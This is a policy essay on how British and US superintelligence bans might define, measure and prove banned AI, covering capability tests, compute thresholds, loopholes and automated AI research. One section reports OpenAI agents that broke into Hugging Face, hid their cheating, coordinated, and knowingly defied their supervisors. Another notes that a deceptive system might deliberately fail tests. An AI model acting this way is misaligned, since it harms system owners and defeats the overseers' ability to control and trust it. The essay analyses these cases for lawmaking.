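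Before comparing Astra with people, a court would have to decide which of these combinations was "the system". The foundation treats the Standard score as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. But a court would need to know what OpenAI's product can do, and OpenAI could supply its own supporting software with the model, so the 99.9% is probably better evidence for a court.

Even so, one set of puzzles does not cover a broad range of domains. Under the wording of 3 September, the prosecution would also need results in subjects such as law, medicine and engineering, along with scores from people who took the same tests under the same conditions. Expert witnesses would argue about whether each test measured the ability it was meant to measure. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

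The wording of 23 September would make a conviction much less likely. A machine can match people on a test they can complete, but it has little room to beat them. To show that Astra exceeds people, the prosecution would need tests that the best people fail. Such tests exist in mathematics and programming, but it is hard to imagine one for managing a difficult employee. A developer might be acquitted because nobody had built the tests, even if its system was better than people in most domains.

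A British court applying clause 3 could ignore the puzzles. It would need evidence of what Astra could do to the authorities, such as results from exercises in which the model attacked copies of police or military networks. An American court considering the disempowerment of humanity would also need to examine whether the model could carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it.

### Specialist systems and cyber weapons

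*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US bill's text refers to most "domains or tasks". A model that proves theorems no mathematician can prove, but is mediocre at everything else, should be legal under the bill because it outperforms people in only one domain. But mathematics contains thousands of tasks, and a prosecutor could list enough of them to outnumber the tasks at which the model is mediocre. A judge would probably reject this argument, since the result would depend on how finely each side divided up its list. Deleting "or tasks" from the bill would prevent the argument.

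The same model might be illegal in Britain if its mathematics could break the encryption that protects military communications. Under the British draft, a model can count as a superintelligence even if it is worse than a schoolchild at most things. In court, cryptographers would have to show that the method worked on systems in use, and intelligence officers would have to explain the damage.

Adaptive malware, hostile software that changes its behaviour to avoid detection, would fail any test that compared it with people. But if it altered its tactics in ways its author had not specified, it would be an AI system under clause 2, and if it could shut down police communications across the country, it could well meet clause 3. The evidence would include an analysis of the code, a trial on a copy of the police network and an estimate of how long the police would be out of action. Because clause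 3 requires the danger to come from the system's own capabilities, the defence might argue that the real damage came from the criminals who stole the passwords and chose the targets.

Prosecutors could charge the criminals under Britain's existing computer misuse laws instead. Security firms that build adaptive tools to test their customers' defences face a greater difficulty, because a tool that can find the weak points in a police network might also be able to disable the network.

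Governments build such tools too. Suppose a British agency develops an adaptive program to disable an enemy's military networks. Those networks may run the same commercial software as British ones, so the program could probably disable those as well. Clause 3 depends on what a system can do, whatever its owner intends, and the prohibition binds the Crown. The government might therefore break the law by developing a weapon for national defence.

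Ministers could reply that a program does not neutralise the armed forces if they command it, but clause 3 does not mention who is in command. A court would have to examine test results that the agency would want to keep secret. An exemption for defence work would remove the difficulty, but it could also allow the armed forces to build an actual superintelligence.

Clause 3 would be better if it covered only systems that can overcome the authorities without meaningful human direction. Clause 5, which lists dangerous skills that may lead to superintelligence, already defines a skill as independent when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or when people merely provide resources at the system's direction. Using that definition in clause 3 would exclude most malware and state cyber tools, because people direct them. It would still cover a system that could run a campaign against the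 authorities by itself.

Neither the malware nor the agency's program comes close to meeting the American threshold. Disabling a country's networks for a week would be a disaster, but people would still be in charge afterwards.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face would probably not count as a superintelligence under any of the definitions, even though they acted without human direction. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios.

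A court would first have to decide whether the system was a single agent or the whole group. If each agent counted separately, a developer could assemble a very powerful system from individually legal agents. It would make more sense to count the group as one system when its members share a task and coordinate their work. The agents' messages to one another would be good evidence of this coordination.

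Even as a group, the agents had shown skill at breaking into computers and hiding what they were doing, which falls far short of covering most domains of human thought. Stealing answers to an assignment is also a long way from disempowering humanity. Clause 3 would not apply to the attack itself either, because Hugging Face is a company, not one of the listed authorities. A British prosecutor would have to show that the agents could have done the same to the government, with serious damage to national security. The logs of the attack would help, but the prosecutor would also need a test of the agents against a copy of a government network.

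Two other terms in S. 2938 fit the incident much better. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as AI behaving contrary to human instructions or subverting them, and "scheming behavior" as AI deceiving people by hiding its capabilities or subverting oversight. Both describe conduct, which leaves records, so they are easier to prove than a capability a system has never used. The bill treats both as incidents for the government to study, not as grounds for a ban.

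Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the US bill would ban. The sponsors' press release lends this some support, since it describes models that can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. The objection is a good one against the bill's separate list of warning signs. It is much weaker against the bill's definition of superintelligence, because a system could have all of these abilities and still be worse than people in most domains and unable to overthrow a government.

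### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The summary of 3 September covered systems that already exhibit superintelligent capabilities and those that can "easily be modified to exhibit" them. Without such a phrase, a developer could evade the ban by disabling a superintelligence's memory before an inspection and restoring it afterwards.

Astra's scores show how much the phrase could matter. Changing the harness raised the model's result by 37 percentage points. If changing a harness counts as an easy modification, a court no longer needs to decide whether the harness is part of the system, because a model with the weaker harness can easily be given the stronger one.

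The word "easily" is ambiguous. OpenAI's engineers can make changes that an ordinary customer could not. An afternoon of further training may be easy, while three months of it in a large data centre probably isn't, though a rich company might find even that easy. If adding computing power counts as a modification, almost any large model might be modifiable into a superintelligence.

American gun law uses similar wording. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 covered magazines that someone could "readily" restore or convert to hold more than ten rounds. In a 2022 rule on firearms, the federal firearms agency listed factors for deciding what "readily" means, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. The Supreme Court rejected a general challenge to that rule in 2025. An AI statute could include a similar list and specify whose expertise and equipment count.

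Proving that a model could easily be modified into a superintelligence would still be harder than proving that a magazine could easily be converted. A gunsmith can convert the magazine and show the result to the judge, but an expert who did the same with a model would create the system the law is meant to prevent. The prosecution would have to rely on smaller changes and argue that further ones would produce a superintelligence.

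The phrase doesn't appear in the press release of 23 September or in Stan's account of the bill text, though a short description could have left it out. If the bill no longer includes it, developers have more reason to stop just short of meeting the definition.

### Measurable definitions of AGI

Researchers have tried to replace the general phrases with grades and scores. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, graded AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. Their performance levels are:

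- emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person;
- competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- expert, at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults;
- virtuoso, at least as good as the top 1%;
- superhuman, better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system must perform at its level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system at the superhuman level is a superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish is a superhuman narrow system. ChatGPT in 2023 was a general system, but only at the emerging level.

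A statute that borrowed these levels would specify which people a system is compared with, and it would clearly exclude the mathematical specialist. If "match" meant matching the median skilled adult, the 3 September wording would apply from the competent level up. But the paper does not supply the tests. According to the paper, a suitable benchmark would have to keep adding new tasks, and a court would still need someone to choose them.

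Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, provided tests and a score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human mental abilities, and divide those abilities into ten areas:

- general knowledge;
- reading and writing;
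- mathematics;
- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory;
- storing long-term memories;
- retrieving long-term memories;
- visual processing;
- auditory processing;
- speed.

Each area is worth 10 percentage points, so a system that met the adult standard in every area would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. On this measure, the 3 September wording would not have covered GPT-5.

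A legislature could put such a score into law, but it would work poorly as the sole definition. It measures AGI and reaches its maximum when a system matches a well-educated adult in every area, so a superintelligent system would score no higher. The score would therefore suit a ban on AGI better than one on superintelligence.

Adding the scores for each area together would also create a loophole. A system that could not store long-term memories could never score more than 90%, so if the law set its limit at 95%, a developer could avoid the ban by leaving that ability out. Banning any system that meets the adult standard in at least six of the ten areas would close this loophole and come closer to the ordinary meaning of "most". It would also make the law much stricter, since the ban would cover systems with several serious weaknesses.

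Developers can train a model for any test they have seen. Clause 25 of the British draft tries to prevent this by letting inspectors test a system without the developer watching. Inspectors can forbid the developer to keep the questions or the detailed results, and ministers may disclose only general conclusions. This secrecy would protect the tests but make them hard to use at trial, because a defendant facing prison needs to see and challenge the evidence. Secret tests are better suited to deciding whether officials should order a company to stop.

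Legislators could use a test score without basing the whole definition on it. British drink-driving law has a general offence of driving while unfit through drink, and a separate offence of driving above a fixed alcohol limit. Clause 13 of the British AI draft applies a weaker version of this approach to dangerous skills, by letting ministers specify test methods and thresholds that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a system's skill has materially improved. The drafters could extend that rule to superintelligence, and ministers could replace the tests as they became too easy for newer models.

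### Proving a capability before anyone uses it

Some campaigners have described AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, objects that the law has to operate before the harm, because extinction would leave no one to enforce it. The British and American bills partly avoid this objection because they ban a system for what it could do, so the law can apply before the system does any harm.

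The most convincing proof that a system can overthrow a government would come only after it had done so. Earlier evidence would have to come from simulations, tests of individual skills and the developer's own forecasts. A system that defeats a simulated police network may fail against real officers who switch to radios and paper. Tests could also underestimate a system that can deceive people, because it might fail them deliberately.

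The British draft reduces the problem by making it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence, or to be reckless about the risk of developing one. Prosecutors do not need a finished system and can use the company's plans, budgets and messages to show what it was trying to build.

A definition that compared the AI with people would make that aim easier to prove, because a company that wants to build an AI better than any human scientist may say so to investors. No sensible company would write down a plan to neutralise the police. Its managers may not want to do that, and could tell the court that they were trying to build a scientist. Under clause 3, the prosecution might then have to rely on recklessness, and persuade the court that an AI scientist of that ability would bring a substantial risk of a system that could overcome the authorities.

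### Open standards

Lawmakers often leave a standard open and let courts apply it. In Britain, juries decide whether driving was dangerous by asking if it fell "far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver", without a list of forbidden manoeuvres. The essay *What could a policy banning AGI look like* similarly questions whether the lack of a definition of AGI is enough to defeat a ban.

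*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* argues that a ban needs clear thresholds. Courts can tolerate some ambiguity in how ordinary crimes are defined, but a mistake about superintelligence might end civilisation. The essay cites nuclear treaties that succeeded by banning concrete steps towards a weapon.

The comparison with driving also has its own weakness. Most jurors have been on the road, and courts have decided thousands of driving cases, so people have a fair idea of where the line is. Courts would have no earlier cases on superintelligence to draw on, and if the first came too late to prevent a catastrophe, they might never hear another.

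An unclear line would keep cautious companies well away, so supporters of a ban may not mind some uncertainty. But bolder companies, which most need restraining, would go closer to it. In the United States, a defendant could also challenge the charge under the constitutional rule against vague criminal laws.

An open standard would be safer if a regulator could rule on projects in advance. Before spending anything on training, a company would describe the system it planned to build, and the regulator would tell it whether the ban applied. The company could appeal the ruling in court. If it went ahead after a refusal, it could hardly claim that it hadn't known the project was banned.

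## Defining the banned work by computing power

Regulators cannot test a model before it is built, so to stop a dangerous system during development they need something they can measure earlier. Several drafters have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform.

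Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a worldwide legal cap on computing power in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer has to know roughly how large a run will be before booking the machines.

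A count of operations is also easier to prove in court than a comparison with human ability. The prosecution would need the developer's records and an engineer to explain them. Large runs are also hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would draw roughly 14 megawatts of power and cost about $310 million at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give.

### Estimating a training run

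The standard approximation for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six.

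For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This run would stay below a limit of 10^25, which the same model would reach at about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta published.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if we count only the parameters used, and about 6 × 10^25 if we count all of them. The lower figure is correct, because the other parameters do no arithmetic for that token. A statute that limits operations avoids the problem, but an official who estimated the number of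 operations from a model's advertised size could overestimate it by a factor of 18.

The time a run takes depends on the chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% of that speed, close to what Meta reported for its large Llama model. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, would cut this to 13 days under the same assumption.

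Chips run faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so drafters have to decide whether an operation on those numbers counts in full. The MIRI draft counts it in full, so a developer who switches to a shorter format finishes sooner but is allowed no more operations. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers can't avoid the count by switching to integers.

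### The proposed thresholds

The thresholds in current law and proposals differ by a factor of 100 or more, and so do the consequences of crossing them.

| Text | Threshold | What it triggers | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US | 10^25 FLOP or more | Development stops during the pause; afterwards developers need a charter | More than 30 by mid-2025 |
| S. 2938, US | More than 10^26 | Developers must join federal testing before deployment | About 10 projected by 2026 |
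| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties | More than 30 by mid-2025 |
| MIRI draft, new models | More than 10^24 | Training is prohibited | 50 to 100 by mid-2025 |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | More than 10^23 | Training is prohibited | Applies to the added training only |
| MIRI draft, monitored training | More than 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run in advance | At least the 50 to 100 above 10^24 |

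The counts for 10^25 and 10^26 come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. Many developers keep their totals secret, so Epoch estimates them from information such as the number of chips and how long training took. The counts for 10^24 are estimates from Scher and colleagues. All of these counts will be higher by now.

The figure for the US ban comes from the bill's section-by-section summary, as Stan reported. At 10^25, the pause would cover the main models of every leading American developer. The threshold in S. 2938 matches the one in Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 treats publishing a model for download as deployment, so a developer could not avoid the testing by giving its model away.

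The MIRI limit would prohibit models that many people already run on their own machines. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but his cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. He would require developers to report their totals from 10^25. This gap between people with the same aim suggests that the evidence does not yet support any particular number.

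Read literally, a definition that covers systems "trained on" 10^25 operations would let a developer start a much larger run and continue until the total exceeded that limit. A pause would work better if it also prohibited starting a run that the developer expects to exceed the limit. The MIRI draft requires an estimate of the total before any run above 10^22 starts, and two inspectors, one American and one Chinese, must approve it in writing.

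The American pause seems to have no exception for repairing a dangerous model. The MIRI draft addresses this problem with its limit on further training. A developer could retrain a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on about 4 billion tokens without approval, or about 40 billion with it, which should be enough to correct many faults.

### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold covers less and less of what it was meant to cover, because better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues compare their caps with the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but that limit didn't loosen over time in this way, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

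One estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, work that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the same work would take 10^25 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The table applies that range to a run that now takes 10,000 H100s 29 days, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

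| Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed for a 29-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $14 million |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | About 1,700 | $2.4 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | $520,000 |
| 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 | About 70 | $95,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 | $65,000 |

At the slow end, a government would still be looking for a large installation, while at the fast end it would be looking for a few racks of equipment that a small company could rent.

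Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A comparable invention could undermine a threshold before officials heard about it.

Later research suggests that small developers, such as someone with 46 chips, may benefit less from better algorithms than the table implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) could reproduce in small-scale experiments only a small part of the estimated gains. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If so, the few companies with huge data centres have gained most. A compute limit would then last longer, but large runs would be more dangerous than a single average rate suggests.

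### Operations that the count can miss

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine ways to improve a model without adding much to its official computing total, including fine-tuning, building on or enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers a question. They still defend thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, and recommend changing the rules to close the gaps.

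The rules need to be precise about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to favour the successful attempts. The formula 6ND covers only the text the model learns from. Suppose a model writes ten solutions of equal length to a problem and learns from the best one. Writing them takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen solution, and learning from it takes another 6. The total of 26 is more than four times what the formula gives. The MIRI definition of a training run expressly includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the discarded attempts count. They should, because the model could not have found the good solution without them.

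Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into a training limit. A model can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer or trying several answers, without any change to its parameters. If using ten times as much computation per answer improved performance as much as a tenfold larger training run, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that the size of this effect varies between tasks. A statute therefore cannot simply convert one kind of computation into the other. Aguirre proposes capping use directly at 10^20 operations a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. But a popular chatbot might need that much to answer harmless requests from millions of people, so the law would have to distinguish one system working on one large problem from many copies working on small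 ones.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, raises the question of whose operations to count. Suppose a company trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. There are at least three defensible totals:

- the small model's own training, about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP;
- that training plus the work of writing the text, about 1.7 × 10^24;
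- both of these plus the larger model's original training, about 4 × 10^25.

The company would be below the US limit on the first two totals and above it on the third. Under the third, anyone who trained a tiny model on a chatbot's answers would also count as a covered developer. Counting the computing power used to generate the text is a better compromise, because it rises with the amount of help the small model received. This count would still miss some of the benefit to the small model, because a small amount of well-chosen text can teach a model a lot.

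Developers could also split a training run to stay under the limit. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trained it with another 9 × 10^24 would pass 10^25 in total without exceeding it in either run. The law could address this by counting the training of a model and of every model it was built from. That works when one company does all the training, but a company that downloads someone else's model may not know how much computing power went into it. The law could require developers to publish the total with each model and let others rely on that figure unless they had reason to doubt it.

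The MIRI draft does not expressly count successive training runs together. Its inspectors would probably notice a series of large runs, since each run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval. Smaller runs don't need approval, so a developer could train an existing model a hundred times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. The total would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the limit on further training.

### Lowering the threshold over time

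If algorithms improve threefold each year, the law could cut its threshold to a third each year. A limit of 10^25 in 2026 would become 3.7 × 10^23 in 2029. But if algorithms actually improved sixfold each year, the 2029 limit would be eight times too high. If they improved only 1.8-fold, it would be more than four times too low, and would stop universities and small companies from doing work that had raised no concern.

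A regulator could revise the figure as evidence came in. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a different definition of an advanced system, but Congress has to approve it, according to Congress Docket. At the threefold rate, a year's delay in Congress would leave the threshold three times too high. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Because a lawful run could become illegal overnight, someone facing prison would need clear notice of the new figure and a chance to stop.

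Regulators could also measure "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods. Heim and Koessler consider it among other alternatives in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). On this measure, 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2029 would count as 10^25 if methods had improved threefold each year since 2026. But companies keep their best methods secret, and an official would have to judge how good they were, so the measure would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

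### Using the threshold to start an inspection

Heim and Koessler think governments should use compute as an initial filter. Regulators would look at any model that crossed the threshold, and tests of the model would then help to decide what its developer had to do. They consider compute the most suitable measure for this first step, but too rough to determine the restrictions by itself. Sara Hooker is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for present thresholds to work well.

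Hooker's criticism has more force against a ban than against a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on an inspection, whereas under a ban the developer has to abandon the model and may face prosecution. Under the MIRI draft, governments would also treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Diplomats might accept such a presumption between states, but a criminal court would find it much harder to apply to a researcher trying to improve weather forecasts. The draft does allow exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.

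Scher and colleagues would reply that an inspection may come too late. They want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once it exists, governments would have to control every copy and every use of it. The disagreement is largely about how sudden progress will be. Inspectors can watch smaller models and stop the next step in time if capabilities grow gradually, but if capabilities can jump between one training run and the next, only a limit set well below the dangerous level gives any protection. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring inspections above a low threshold and banning training above a higher one.

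### Limits on hardware

A law can also limit the machines that a developer may run without supervision. The MIRI draft would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At 40% of full speed, they take 18 days and five years, respectively. A developer who stayed within the chip limit could still break the training limit, but would have to hide the work for years.

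Such a limit also restricts reinforcement learning, distillation and long reasoning, because all of them use chips. Officials only have to determine how much equipment someone has, not which operations count as training.

Developers would then try to split their equipment between sites. An earlier US Senate bill, published on GovInfo, defined a covered data centre as "physically co-located machines" with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. Two sites with 60,000 each would both fall below that threshold. The MIRI draft covers chips in different places if they have a fast connection or work together on the same task. It also limits their combined memory, to make it harder to spread one large model across many small, unmonitored groups of chips.

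The British bill covers computing power but sets no numerical threshold. Clause 4 of ControlAI's May draft defines compute as the capacity to perform operations on equipment designed or configured mainly for AI, and requires ministers to list it as a precursor resource. The compute provisions are for monitoring suppliers, and exceeding a certain amount is not in itself an offence. This keeps a figure that would soon become obsolete out of the statute, but developers have no level of compute below which their work is certainly lawful.

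Better algorithms would also eventually make a hardware limit ineffective. If a task needs 10,000 H100s today and the requirement falls threefold each year, 16 would be enough in a little under six years. If it falls sixfold each year, that would take about three and a half years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they want to restrict research into better algorithms too.

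## Banning steps towards superintelligence: automated AI research and dangerous skills

Better algorithms will gradually weaken any limit on computing power, so the British and American bills also restrict other precursors of superintelligence, including dangerous skills and lines of research. A ban on precursors applies well before anyone builds a superintelligent system, and prosecutors have to prove only that someone took a step towards one. Similarly, Britain makes it an offence to make or keep explosives in suspicious circumstances, even if the person never builds a bomb. But most of the steps towards superintelligence also have ordinary uses, as explosives do in quarrying.

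Both bills cover automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with little human direction. The worry is that each improvement could speed up the next. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, discussed a paper on whether this feedback could sustain itself. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The first ten generations would take about four and a half years, and the next ten less than six months. If each generation took 10% longer than the last, progress would slow down. In the first case, a legislature that waited for clear evidence of danger could easily act too late.

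### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's May draft of the British bill divides precursors into three classes, with stricter rules for each successive class. A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to a process that materially contributes to developing a superintelligence. Compute is one, and ministers could list others, perhaps specialised memory chips. Large suppliers would have to keep records of their customers for the government.

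A precursor skill is an ability whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four:

- cyberattack, meaning the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems;
- manipulation, meaning the ability to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public;
- acquiring money, enough to pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
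- developing high-risk technology, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or robots that can injure people.

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. For example, a program that chose its own victims, wrote to them and broke into their accounts would count, but one that sent fraudulent emails written by its owner would not.

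Clause 13 would require ministers to prescribe precautions against improving these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and watch for other abilities that might carry over to them. Deliberately improving one of these skills could also be a crime. If a skill approached a dangerous level anyway, a minister could order the developer to stop or change what it was doing for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had obeyed every rule.

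A precursor accelerant is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Ministers would have to list automated AI research and development as one, and clause 14 would make it an offence to intentionally engage in it. The draft describes this research broadly enough to cover most of what an AI laboratory does, including forming hypotheses, training models, generating data and designing AI chips. Ministers could add more skills and accelerants, but Parliament would have to vote for them.

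The US bill has a single class, "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Reason "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six characteristics it lists. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system. The first characteristic is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reported that the others include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions.

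| Precursor | British draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Banned if the AI acts with "material autonomy" | Banned trait, which also covers greatly accelerating research |
| Breaking into computers | Precautions, if the system can do it independently | Banned trait |
| Weapons design | Precautions, if the system can do it independently | Banned trait, which also covers helping a person |
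| Deceiving people | Precautions, if the system can independently manipulate people into serious harm | Banned trait |
| Modifying its own functions | Banned only as part of automated research | Banned trait |
| Compute | Suppliers monitored | Separate threshold for the pause |

The British bill mostly regulates developers' conduct, while the American bill bans systems based on their capabilities. The phrase "could lead to" is also very open-ended. If the six traits are only examples, a court might have to decide whether good long-term memory also counts.

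### Material autonomy

AI laboratories already use AI throughout their work, so the British draft prohibits automated research only where the AI acts with material autonomy. A prosecutor would have to show that:

1. the AI determined or materially influenced the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research; and
2. no person had specified or approved them in advance of each material stage.

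The AI must also do the research "to a substantial extent", which the draft does not define.

The first condition is easy to meet, because any good suggestion a researcher adopts has influenced the research, so most cases would depend on the second. If the second condition were read strictly, nobody could comply with it when an AI produces its own design, because a person cannot approve a design that does not exist yet. A court would more likely accept approval given after the AI produced the design but before the laboratory acted on it.

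The draft does not define a material stage either. Choosing a new training method is surely one, but if every experiment also counts, there would be far more paperwork. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 AI agents and each reaches a new stage twice a day. If a researcher needs half an hour to understand each proposal, the laboratory needs 100 hours of reading a day, or more than 12 full-time reviewers. One person could instead approve all 200 proposals without reading them.

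Clause 6, which defines accelerants, does not clearly forbid this. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such rule for approving research. A defence lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to require real control and chose not to. Repeating the "nominal or perfunctory" wording in clause 6 would fix this. The definition of material autonomy also needs correcting because it refers to the wrong subsection.

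Genuine approval would be valuable largely because it would slow research down. If people have to understand each stage before the next begins, AI cannot improve much faster than they can follow.

### Applying the test to current work

Laboratories often use a program to try hundreds of combinations of training settings, such as how strongly to correct a model after each mistake. In the personal blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) calls this a weak form of self-improvement. It would be lawful under the British draft without further sign-off, because an engineer chooses the goal, the settings and the search method before the program starts. A laboratory would break the law if it let an AI system abandon the search and start designing and training new kinds of model without asking anyone.

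A coding assistant is also lawful when a programmer asks for a piece of training code, reads it and decides whether to run it. The same assistant could be unlawful if the programmer left it overnight to change the training method, run the experiment, study the results and change the method again. The programmer's approval that evening would cover only the first experiment and any new methods the programmer had approved as possible next steps.

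AI can also design the chips that laboratories use to train AI. Engineers typically give the system components and a measure of success, such as shorter wiring, and it proposes a layout. If nobody checked the layout before sending it to the factory, this could count as automated AI research. One engineer's approval of the finished layout would probably be enough to avoid this, because the AI made its choices in a single stage. If the same AI designed a chip mainly for video games, clause 14 would not apply, even if the design was just as advanced.

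Company figures on automated research are harder to fit into the British test. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Claude does this work under human supervision, but that could mean that a person approves each plan in advance, or that a person watches and can step in. Under the British draft, the work would be lawful in the first case and could be a crime in the second. Anywhere from none to all of that 26% could be lawful, depending on when people approved the work. One approval at the start of a long project would cover only its first stage if Claude later changed direction.

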